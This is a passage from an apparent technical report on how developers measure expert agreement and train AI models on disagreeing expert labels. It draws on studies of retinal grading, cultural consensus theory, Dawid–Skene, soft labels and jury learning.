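This measures how well the average ranks the replies. If the exact score matters too, level noise / k joins the denominator.

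Repeat scoring is useful for diagnosis, but adding new experts improves the target more. Suppose the item variance is 1.0, pattern noise is 0.6 and occasion noise is 0.3. Three experts scoring once give a reliability of 0.77. If the same three score everything twice, it rises to 0.80, while six experts scoring once reach 0.87 with the same number of judgments.

Repeated ratings alone are the weakest test, because experts who all learned the same odd rule will still apply it a month later. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends repeating the ratings at different times and with different groups of raters. Only a new group can expose the shared rule. A crossed design with a single panel has the same weakness, because it counts whatever the members share as item variance. With a second panel, the developer can estimate the panel's share, P, separately.

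As with the intraclass correlation, the results extend to other experts only if the panel represents them. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) assumes, as is standard, that its raters are representative, but it used only two human raters.

A large dataset cannot replace a crossed one, in which every judge rates the same items. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analyzed 239,521 ratings from a website where 12,649 invited specialists recommend biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. Differences in the judges' severity accounted for 11.5 percent of the variation in ratings, and differences in how they weighted a paper's features accounted for another 49.5 percent. The papers and their journals accounted for 7 percent.

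The 49.5 percent is less certain than it looks because the features came from tags, such as "New Finding", that the judges attached themselves. If one judge uses that tag only for papers they love and another uses it for everything, they will appear to weight novelty differently even if they would agree about every paper. When Ward and colleagues shuffled the features at random, the figure fell to 0.6 percent, so the pattern is real, but shuffling can't show whether it comes from the judges' standards or their tagging. The papers averaged only 1.2 ratings each, and no judge rated the same paper twice, so occasion noise can't be measured.

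### Estimating competence from agreement alone

Anthropologists often question people about a culture without knowing the right answers themselves. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed a way to estimate both the answers and how well each person knows them, now called cultural consensus theory. It makes three assumptions:

- One set of correct answers applies to everyone.
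- People answer independently, so they match only because they know the same answers or guess alike.
- Each person has a fixed competence D, the probability of knowing the answer to any question.

Someone who doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among L options. Person i is therefore right with probability D_i + (1 − D_i) / L, and two people give the same answer with probability

M_ij = D_i × D_j + (1 − D_i × D_j) / L.

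Rearranging this gives the product of their competences from how often they match:

D_i × D_j = (L × M_ij − 1) / (L − 1).

Suppose three physicians mark 100 replies as acceptable or not, so L is 2. Physicians 1 and 2 match on 86 replies, 1 and 3 on 77, and 2 and 3 on 74. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Physician 1's competence is √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9, so physician 2's is 0.8 and physician 3's is 0.6.

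With two options, each person's vote gets a weight of log((1 + D) / (1 − D)), which is 2.94, 2.20 and 1.39 for physicians 1, 2 and 3. The majority is 98 percent likely to be right if physicians 1 and 2 outvote 3, but only 65 percent likely if 2 and 3 outvote 1, though a simple majority vote would treat both results alike.

Romney and colleagues tested the theory on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions. The competences they estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those estimated from the real answers. The weighted votes gave the right answer to 39 questions. The exception was whether an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. Most of the students thought so, but Kirk Douglas played the role.

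The theory also includes a test of whether a single set of answers exists. If it does, one factor should explain most of the pattern of matches between people's answers, and everyone should be positively related to that factor. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not. The main factor explained 69 percent of the variation and the next one 8 percent, so they shared a set of beliefs. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the two largest factors explained 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people were negatively related to the larger one. Romney and colleagues concluded that the remedy questions had no common answer key.

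This check is of little use with a panel of three, because three match rates are just enough to calculate three competences and leave nothing to test the fit. Pooling both panels from the audit would work better. The main factor would then be only about three times as large as the next, compared with almost nine times for contagion, and the smaller factor would separate the two panels.

The method measures how well each person knows the group's answers, so it cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose a trainer has taught the three physicians a bad rule that makes them all give the same wrong verdict on 20 of the 100 replies, while they agree as often as before on the other 80. Because they now agree more often overall, their estimated competences rise to 0.92, 0.85 and 0.69, but their real accuracy falls from 95, 90 and 80 percent to 76, 72 and 64 percent. The calculation gives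 more than 99.9 percent confidence to each of the 20 wrong verdicts.

The formal model is also limited to answers from a fixed list of categories, according to the guide *Cultural consensus theory*, though an informal version needs fewer assumptions. Romney and colleagues say that preferences, such as judgments of taste, need a different kind of model.

### Asking experts to predict other experts' answers

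Sometimes a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. Most people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while those who know it is Harrisburg also know they are in the minority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person to answer a question and predict how others will answer. They then pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

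The reasoning compares two possible worlds. Say that 60 percent of people would call Philadelphia the capital in a world where it isn't, and 90 percent in a world where it is. People know these figures but not which world they live in. Someone who gives a probability of q to the world where it isn't the capital predicts a "yes" share of

q × 60% + (1 − q) × 90%.

The predicted share of "yes" votes is always between 60 and 90 percent. The actual share is 60 percent, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. Prelec and colleagues prove that the surprisingly popular answer is the right one for any yes-or-no question if enough people take part, they all reason this way from the same background knowledge, and not everyone votes for the right answer.

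Suppose ten physicians judge whether a dose in a chatbot's reply is safe. Seven say yes and predict that 90 percent of the panel will agree. Three have read a recent warning, say no, and predict that 80 percent will say yes. The average prediction for "safe" is 87 percent, but only 70 percent choose it. "Unsafe" therefore wins with a minority of the votes because more physicians chose it than the panel predicted.

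If none of the ten has read the warning, all of them say "safe". They might each predict 95 percent agreement, which would make "safe" both popular and surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can find only the answer that best fits the evidence people have.

The method can also fail when a minority holds firmly to a wrong answer. Suppose two of the ten believe a discredited theory about the drug, correctly expect to be outvoted, and predict that 85 percent will answer "safe". The other eight have never heard of the theory and predict 97 percent. The average prediction is about 95 percent, but only 80 percent answer "safe", so the method picks the discredited answer. The proof excludes such cases because it assumes that a view is more common if it is true than if it is false.

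The method made 21 percent fewer errors than majority voting in tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It also beat majority voting in the skin lesion test, where 25 dermatologists judged photographs of lesions already diagnosed by biopsy. A panel of three is too small for the method because one vote moves the result by 33 percentage points.

Developers could look for panel-specific standards by asking members to predict how colleagues outside the panel would judge each reply. If all nine members of a panel reject a reply but expect only half of their profession to do the same, they suspect that their standard is unusual. This would take seconds per reply, but could reveal only the peculiarities that members are aware of.

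### How medical-imaging teams check labels

Most checks that developers use aim to make experts agree. In *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people from four teams at one organization building AI for eye, skin, radiology and pathology images. An engineer and a clinician usually drafted the labeling task and written guidelines, which ran from 2 to 87 pages, and a few trusted experts tried them out. One team then calculated Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, talked to the experts about the cases they disagreed on, rewrote the guidelines and repeated the process until alpha passed a set threshold.

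These trials reveal misunderstandings that could ruin much of the data. A pathology team that had skipped them discovered that half its experts had read a question one way and half another, which made at least half the data useless. But revising the guidelines until the experts agree can also teach them a rule specific to one project, as calibration sessions can. A good alpha therefore shows only that people can follow the guidelines.

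All four teams next tested new labelers on "gold" cases, for which they already had answers from established clinical processes. Labelers saw explanations of their mistakes, and at least one team had them retake the test until they scored 100 percent. One clinician recalled that the best labeler on a glaucoma project was an optometrist, because glaucoma specialists tended to trust their instincts over the guidelines. Favoring labelers who follow the guidelines makes sense if the aim is consistency, but it also means that a specialist with a sound reason to reject a guideline would look like a poor labeler.

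After the main work began, three of the teams relied on spot checks of individual answers. The fourth monitored its labelers automatically by hiding gold cases among the ordinary ones, and caught one who worked much faster than the rest and marked almost every image as healthy. This labeler had missed almost all of the disease, but their overall accuracy looked nearly normal because disease was rare. The other teams said gold cases were too difficult or costly to obtain, and their spot checks could have missed a similar labeler. None of the checks that Freeman and colleagues describe involved a second group writing its own guidelines.

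### What an outsider would need to see

An average agreement score lets outsiders check very little. They would need records such as these:

| Record | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Each expert's own judgments, under a code name, from before any discussion | Measure leniency and pattern noise, and see what discussion changed |
| Dates, and any repeated items | Measure inconsistency and look for drift |
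| Every version of the guidelines, with the agreement each produced | See which rules created the agreement |
| How the developer found, screened and trained the experts, and how many refused or left | Recruit a comparable second panel |
| Who or what drafted each target, and how the developer combined judgments | Separate the experts' views from those of an AI or a manager |
| A random sample of the items | Run the replication |

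Dates and labelers' code names are important for these tests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether many labelers' choices shift together after a change of rubric, company policy or workload, which would point to a shared influence. They note that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the labeler, and often lack a record of each labeler's earlier tasks.

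Some of these records can't be public because they contain patients' details or could identify an expert in a small specialty. A developer could still let an independent researcher use them under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer will release only one thing, the sample of items is the most useful, because an outsider with the questions and the original targets can recruit a second panel without the developer's help.

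## Ways of training on experts who disagree

The choice of training method depends on why the experts disagree. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper about labeling political texts, separates disagreement that a better-designed task would reduce from disagreement that comes from who the labelers are. Averaging the experts' answers cancels careless mistakes but can also erase a school of thought. Keeping every answer avoids that loss, but it keeps the mistakes too.

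| Method | Disagreement it suits | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or average | Random slips | Experts share a mistake or fall into camps |
| Adjudication | Overlooked details, vague definitions | Information is missing, or values conflict |
| Dawid–Skene algorithm | Raters of unequal skill | Several raters share a peculiarity |
| Soft labels | Borderline cases | Few experts judge each item |
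| Separate prediction for each expert | Stable habits and thresholds | An expert has judged few items |
| Jury learning | Groups that want different things | The data contain too few members of a group |
| Adding information | Missing context | Users can't supply it |
| Keeping only criteria that every author writes | One author's quirks | Authors share a quirk, or only one knows something important |
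| Stating the disagreement or naming a guideline | Schools of thought | Nobody knows how the profession divides |

### Majority votes and averages

A vote works well when experts make random slips, because a model sees many similar cases and the errors are spread across different wrong answers. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested this with images of handwritten digits whose correct labels they knew. When they replaced half of the training labels with random wrong ones, a small neural network misread only 2.3 percent of new digits, compared with 1.0 percent when every label was correct. With 80 percent of the labels wrong, it misread 8.2 percent, and 60,000 labels of that quality were worth about as much as 1,000 correct ones.

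This worked only because the wrong labels were scattered evenly over the other nine digits. If the labelers had all mistaken 4s for 9s, the network would have learned to do the same.

Majority votes can also contradict each other when different people judge different items. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two posts that contain the same phrase but get opposite labels, because most of one post's judges found the phrase offensive and most of the other's didn't. Two nearly identical medical replies could get opposite targets if one went to cautious physicians and the other to less cautious ones. A developer who keeps only the majority label can't tell why the targets conflict.

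The majority's answers may not closely match any one expert's judgment. The 2023 version of *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, cites a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89 percent of the images. Pooling experts' choices between answers has a related problem. It works like a Borda count, so it can favor a compromise that every group considers poor.

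### Discussion until everyone agrees

Some of the best evidence on adjudication comes from diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it on a five-point scale from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs. They then reviewed every disputed photograph together until all three agreed on a grade.

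In their final grades, 210 photographs showed moderate disease or worse. A majority vote on their first grades would have missed 25 of these, or 11.9 percent. The same three people set the final grades, so this comparison can't prove that discussion made them more accurate, but the reasons for the disagreements suggest that it did. When Krause and colleagues compared the final grades with the majority view of three general ophthalmologists, 36 percent of the differences came from tiny bulges in blood vessels that the ophthalmologists had missed. Another 20 percent came from marks such as dust on the lens, which can look like disease. Once somebody points out a bulge or a speck of dust, the others can check it for themselves.

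The adjudicated grades also made it easier to see when a model had improved. With higher-resolution images, a model's score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 (1 is perfect) against the adjudicated grades, but hardly changed against the majority vote. The team needed adjudicated grades only for the photographs it used to choose the model's settings, which were about 0.2 percent of its development photographs, and it kept the cheaper labels for the other 1.7 million.

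But discussion can also create a rule specific to one project. The specialists found gray areas in the official definitions and agreed on more precise ones. For swelling near the center of the retina, they had to decide how close to the center a fatty deposit must be to count. Some had used a limit of two disc diameters (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), and the group settled on one disc diameter for the test photographs. The limit was two for the adjudicated photographs that the team used to choose settings. Specialists in full agreement would therefore count a deposit at one and a half disc diameters in those photographs but not in the test photographs.

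For retinopathy grades, there is good evidence that adjudication gives similar results with different people. In a later experiment, five panels of three retina specialists each adjudicated the same 499 photographs. Four panels worked remotely, and their agreement with the panel that met in person ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 on weighted kappa, which treats near misses as less serious. Few projects in any field have tested this so directly with separate panels.

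Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, describe remote adjudication. Each of three specialists first labels every image alone. Disputed images then go to one specialist at a time, who writes their reasoning in a shared thread and may change their label. The process stops when all three agree or after 15 rounds. In the study, the specialists agreed immediately on 329 of 499 images and discussed the other 170.

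The team also showed some of these discussions to eye care professionals with less specialized training. Compared with colleagues who saw only which answers they had got wrong, these readers better understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis and became more accurate on one of four diseases. Written discussions could help train new labelers, but they could also pass on a panel's private rules to people outside it.

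Even specialists can grade inconsistently. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, a Polish study, three retina specialists with no special training in grading agreed on 385 of 670 eyes. All three agreed on severity for only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, so a vote among such graders is least dependable for the patients who most need a correct grade.

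Discussion can't supply missing information. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* that if a photograph doesn't contain enough information to identify a condition, neither better training nor adjudication will settle the diagnosis. Experts can also reach agreement for social reasons, which may have happened when the sleep technologists settled all 30 of the disputed half-minute stretches they discussed. Schaekermann and colleagues, who ran that study, cite an argument that dissenting positions often rest on particular data that get lost when a group is pushed toward consensus. The suggested remedy is to have independent subgroups discuss the same problem, which would also show whether they reach the same answer.

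### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating the right answers and each rater's error rates together, when nobody knows either. It has four steps:

1. Take the majority answer to each item as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate how often each rater is right by that standard.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with fewer estimated errors.
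4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The full version estimates a separate error rate for each rater and each correct answer, so it can allow for a doctor who often misses disease but never reports it when it is absent. One round is short enough to work through if each rater has a single accuracy. Suppose physicians A, B and C mark 100 replies as acceptable or not.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Replies |
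|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 |
| A | 6 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 20 |

Measured against the majority, A is right 94 percent of the time, B 96 percent and C 80 percent. Assume that both answers are equally common and that the physicians' errors are independent. When A and B outvote C, the odds in favor of their answer are

(0.94 / 0.06) × (0.96 / 0.04) / (0.80 / 0.20) = 94 to 1,

or a probability of 99 percent. The same calculation gives 86 percent when B and C outvote A, and 72 percent when A and C outvote B.

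The algorithm then recalculates each physician's accuracy, weighting each answer by its new probability. A drops to 93.5 percent, B stays at 96.0 and C drops to 78.2. After many more rounds, the figures settle at 93.0, 96.5 and 77.9 percent.

If C was careless, this is what the developer wants. But suppose that A and B trained at the same clinic, where they learned to reject any reply that mentions medication, and that the rest of the profession considers this rule wrong. If the rule caused all 20 of their disagreements with C, and the majority was right about everything else, then C was right on all 100 replies, B on 76 and A on 74. In that case, the algorithm has ranked the best physician last because C agreed with the majority least often.

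With only three physicians, a simple vote would also have chosen the clinic's answer. The weighting makes the problem worse when more physicians take part. Suppose two others, each with an estimated accuracy of 80 percent, agree with C on one of the disputed replies. A vote would favor C's answer three to two, but the algorithm would still give the clinic's answer a probability of 85 percent. A peculiarity that two raters share can therefore outweigh the correct judgment of three others.

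If a developer knows the real outcomes for some of the items, it can avoid this circularity by using them instead of the majority vote to estimate the experts' accuracy. C would then get the most weight. Without outcomes, the gains can be small. When Guan and colleagues relabeled their retinal photographs with a later algorithm of the same family, the trained model's error rate went from 23.83 to 23.74 percent.

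### Soft labels and uncertain diagnoses

A soft label records how the experts' votes divided. If two of three psychiatrists approve a reply, the target is 67 percent "approve" and 33 percent "reject". Training then reduces

loss = −Σ q_k × log p_k,

where q_k is the share of experts who chose answer k and p_k is the model's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the two match. If 60 percent of experts would approve a certain kind of reply, the model learns to output about 60 percent. Majority votes from panels of nine would have taught it 73 percent.

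The shares are unreliable when few experts judge each item. With three experts, 28 percent of these divided replies would get a unanimous vote by chance and seem uncontroversial. A model can still learn the right share by averaging over many similar replies, but the label on any one reply is weak evidence of that share.

A soft label is also easy to misread as the probability that a diagnosis is correct. If 60 percent of dermatologists call a mole malignant, the chance that it is cancer could be much lower than 60 percent if those doctors are being cautious, or much higher if they noticed something the others missed.

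Stutz and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to photographs of skin conditions. Each dermatologist had listed the conditions they considered possible, in order of likelihood. Earlier researchers had merged the lists with a fixed formula and treated the top condition as the truth. Stutz and colleagues instead calculated a range of possible answers and how well the lists supported each.

As a simplified example, suppose three dermatologists choose between "benign" and "cancer", and before they vote, every possible split of opinion among dermatologists is equally likely. If they vote two to one for "benign", there is a 69 percent chance that most dermatologists would agree with them. If they are unanimous, the chance is 94 percent. The method also has a setting for how much to trust the experts. Counting each vote double raises the 69 percent to 77 percent. Since nobody knows the right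 setting, Stutz and colleagues suggest trying several and comparing the results.

The correct diagnosis was uncertain for a large part of the team's dermatology collection. Treating the top-ranked condition as the truth made models look much more accurate than they did when the team allowed for this uncertainty. Scores also changed by several percentage points depending on how much the team trusted the dermatologists, and this could change which model scored best. Uncertainty was much rarer in a well-known collection of 10,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with about 50 labelers per image. Only 178 of those photographs had a top label that was less than 99 percent certain.

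Like the Dawid–Skene algorithm, this method assumes that the experts judge independently, so it gives no warning of a mistake they share.

### A separate prediction for each expert

Soft labels don't record which expert gave which label, but a model can also learn to predict each expert's label. Guan and colleagues tried this in 2017 with 126,522 retinal photographs. The doctors who graded them agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time, and with their own earlier grades 71 percent of the time.

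The team built a neural network with 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the other doctors together. The outputs shared most of the network, but each learned only from its own doctor's or group's grades. Averaging the 31 predictions gave an error rate of 21.9 percent, compared with 23.8 percent for a network trained on the doctors' average opinion.

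The team then let the network learn how much weight to give each output. For every training photograph, the network combined the predictions for the doctors who had not graded that photograph and compared the result with the grades the photograph had received. This lowered the error rate to 20.6 percent. Unlike the Dawid–Skene algorithm, this method gave more weight to an output that was about as accurate as the others but made different mistakes, because such an output added new information.

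Three retina specialists set the correct grades for this test, settling their differences by discussion. The team had removed all of these specialists' grades from the training data, so the improvement was measured against an outside panel's grades. This is better evidence than closer agreement with the doctors who supplied the training labels.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used the same approach in 2021 on 27,665 social media posts, which 18 people had labeled as hate speech or not. Predicting each person's label and then taking a vote matched the majority label better (an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100) than training on the majority label did (57.3). Training 18 separate models took seven times as long and scored lower, at 53.5, probably because some of those models had few posts to learn from.

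The predictions also varied more when the model's majority prediction was wrong. On a measure of spread with a maximum of 0.25, the average was 0.170 when the majority was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. A developer could send cases with a wide spread to a person, although this would miss some errors.

The method worked less well when people had supplied few labels. In a second collection, 82 people had marked emotions in Reddit comments, some of them judging fewer than 100. Separate predictions did worse than ordinary training on four of six emotions. When the team kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, separate predictions did better on four, though the differences were small. Few expert panels could supply that many labels per person. HealthBench's physicians, for example, averaged about 330 judgments each.

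Current language models need far fewer examples per person. The best recent comparison is a competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), which used four collections of text with conflicting labels. Fifteen teams tried to predict the split of labels for each text, each person's answer, or both. The three best systems all predicted each person's answer first and then added up the answers.

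The winning system filled a language model's prompt with as many of a person's earlier answers as would fit. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while details such as age and gender made almost no difference. The runner-up, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, used ten examples per person.

In two of the collections, the same four people judged 500 items and explained their answers, much as a small expert panel would. One of these collections asked whether one sentence follows from another. The best system predicted individual answers there with an error rate of 0.12, compared with 0.35 for always guessing the most common answer. The best systems also used the explanations, so a developer with a small panel has good reason to ask for them. The developer should then check that the gains hold on new questions that no expert has explained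 yet.

Prediction was much harder in a collection of online exchanges where 506 people had looked for irony. The winner's error rate was 0.29, compared with 0.32 for guessing, and no other system did significantly better than guessing. Everyone in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a model could predict a new person's judgments. None of the tasks required professional expertise.

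Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem when they tested several such methods on a large group of datasets in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* The methods predicted people best when those people tended to agree with others, and having more ratings from a person did not reliably help. They may therefore be worst at predicting the dissenting experts whose views they are supposed to preserve.

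*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups people who tend to agree and trains the model on each group's labels. On subjective language tasks, this did better than either a majority vote or a separate model for each person. Grouping could help an expert who has given few judgments, but a lone dissenter on a small panel has no like-minded colleagues to be grouped with.

### Choosing a jury

If a model can predict how individual labelers would rate something, its user can choose which labelers' predicted ratings to use. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user describe a jury, such as six men and six women with particular backgrounds. The software repeatedly draws juries of labelers who fit the description, predicts how each labeler would rate a new comment, and reports a typical verdict across the juries. It also shows each juror's predicted vote and finds the smallest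 change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

In the team's trial, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The share of non-white members on their juries was 2.9 times that in the pool of labelers behind a large existing dataset, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. This changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments. The predictions missed individual jurors' ratings by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted the same rating for every juror.

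A clinic for teenagers could use this method to give most of the jury seats to therapists who work with adolescents. This makes the choice of experts visible, but the method doesn't determine who has the right to make that choice. The data must also contain enough experts of each kind. If only one of three psychiatrists takes a cultural approach and a jury has six seats for that approach, the same psychiatrist would fill all six.

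### Supplying what was missing

Sometimes the best way to handle a disagreement is to add missing context to the question. HealthBench's physicians disagreed about twice as often when a question lacked context, and neither voting nor modeling each physician would supply it.

A developer could ask each expert which missing fact would change their verdict, write versions of the question that fill in that fact differently, and collect new labels. For the chatbot user with a sore throat, one version might describe a healthy adult and another a child with a fever. If the physicians agree on each version, missing information caused the disagreement, and the model can learn to ask for the person's age and temperature when a user leaves them out. If the physicians still disagree, the developer can look for another cause.

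In medical imaging, the missing information may be the result of another test. Krause and colleagues note that a proper diagnosis of swelling at the center of the retina requires three-dimensional images or a different kind of scan, but their specialists had only flat photographs. Giving the specialists one of these would probably help more than having them discuss the photographs further.

This approach has limits. Missing context explained only a small part of the disagreement in HealthBench, and users often can't answer a follow-up question.

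### Criteria that every author writes

A developer can also use rubrics to remove one author's quirks, by having several authors write criteria separately and keeping only the criteria that all of them came up with. This is stricter than asking reviewers to approve a finished rubric.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ConRub-Med* with AI models as the authors. For each of 5,166 questions, most of them medical, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote 20 to 30 criteria. A fourth model removed errors and grouped criteria that meant the same thing. The team kept only groups with criteria from all three authors, up to ten per question, and added two general criteria on accuracy and appropriateness.

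The team then trained copies of a small language model with four different sets of rubrics. Before training, the model scored 6.3 on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench.

| Source of the rubrics | HealthBench-Hard | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 23.6 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 24.0 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 26.0 | 82.3 |
| Only criteria all three wrote | 32.7 | 45.3 |

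Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so the shared criteria moved the model closer to a physicians' standard than any single author's criteria did. Two medical experts also compared rubrics for 17 questions without knowing their source, and judged 99 percent of the shared criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86 percent of a single author's.

Training on the shared criteria also lowered the model's score on a separate test of following precise instructions, from 87.3 to 45.3. After Zhu and colleagues changed the scoring to penalize false statements and added direct comparisons between tied answers, the HealthBench-Hard score rose to 39.0 and the instruction score recovered to 74.7. They trained only one model for each condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The fourth model's error removal may also account for part of the gain.

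Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well with human experts. If a share p of experts would think of a criterion, and three of them write independently, the chance that all three include it is p³. That chance is 73 percent for a criterion that 90 percent of experts would write, 22 percent for one that 60 percent would write, and about 3 percent for one that 30 percent would write. Requiring all three to include a criterion would filter out most quirks, but it would also remove a warning that only a heart specialist knows to include. Requiring only two of the three would raise the chances to 97, 65 and 22 percent.

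Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that useful criteria can be lost and that all three criteria writers may make the same mistake. The writers could also consult the same reference material, where it existed, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A developer who uses this method with experts should therefore choose writers with different training and have another specialist check the rejected criteria for anything important.

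### Stating the disagreement or naming a standard

When experts follow different schools of thought, the panel can write training targets that describe the disagreement. For a boy whose growth hormone level lies between two national cutoffs, the panel could write that American doctors would usually call the level low and doctors in many other countries would not. Both groups could accept that answer as accurate, even though they would disagree about a plain "low" or "normal".

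A developer can also train the model to follow whichever standard the user or hospital specifies. Each training question would state the guideline and its date, and only answers that follow that guideline would serve as targets. This would have resolved the conflict between the two sets of retinal photographs, since "a deposit within one disc diameter" and "a deposit within two" are both clear instructions. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest a similar approach for content moderation, in which one model could adapt its predictions to different value systems without separate training for each.

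A small panel can show that experts disagree, but it can't measure how common each view is. If two of three randomly chosen experts favor a treatment, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the whole profession that favors it runs from 9 to 99 percent. A model that learned to say "most doctors recommend this" from such a vote could be badly wrong. It could also present one expert's eccentric view as a respected school of thought. Developers need a larger survey or published guidelines before they train a model to describe how a profession is divided.

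### Whether to keep the disagreement

Cabitza and colleagues argue for keeping experts' disagreements in the data, a position they call perspectivism. In its weak form, developers collect many opinions but may still combine them into one label, while in its strong form they keep all the opinions through training and testing. They reason that experts can differ without anyone being wrong, and that on very difficult cases the few who are right may be outvoted. A developer who stores only the majority label can't recover the minority's answer later.

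The main objection is that people who consult a professional usually need one answer they can act on. A surgeon has to decide whether to operate, and a client whether to sign the contract. If the decision turns out badly, the professional has to defend it, and "40 percent of my colleagues would have done the same" is a weak defense. A list of conflicting opinions can also leave the decision to the person least able to judge between them.

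Keeping every opinion may also give mistakes the same weight as considered views. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) notes that labelers can disagree because a task is difficult, as well as because they have different perspectives. A developer who treats every minority label as a perspective would teach the model some errors.

Cabitza and colleagues accept that a system's output may have to be a single label. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when to combine the opinions. A developer can store every expert's judgment, test the model against all of them, and still have it give one recommendation. The retinal model of Krause and colleagues shows why combining them late is useful. It produced a confidence score for each grade of disease, and the team set low cut-offs so that it would miss few patients. The model's grade was at least two steps away from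 the specialists' in 56 photographs, and too severe in 53 of those. A clinic with few eye doctors could raise the cut-offs to reduce false alarms without collecting new labels, which it could not do with a model trained to output only "refer" or "don't refer".

The case for a single answer is strongest when delay is dangerous or when one expert has overlooked something. Someone who may be having a heart attack needs to be told what to do. But the family of a healthy, short boy has time to hear that specialists disagree about treatment, and good reason to want to know.
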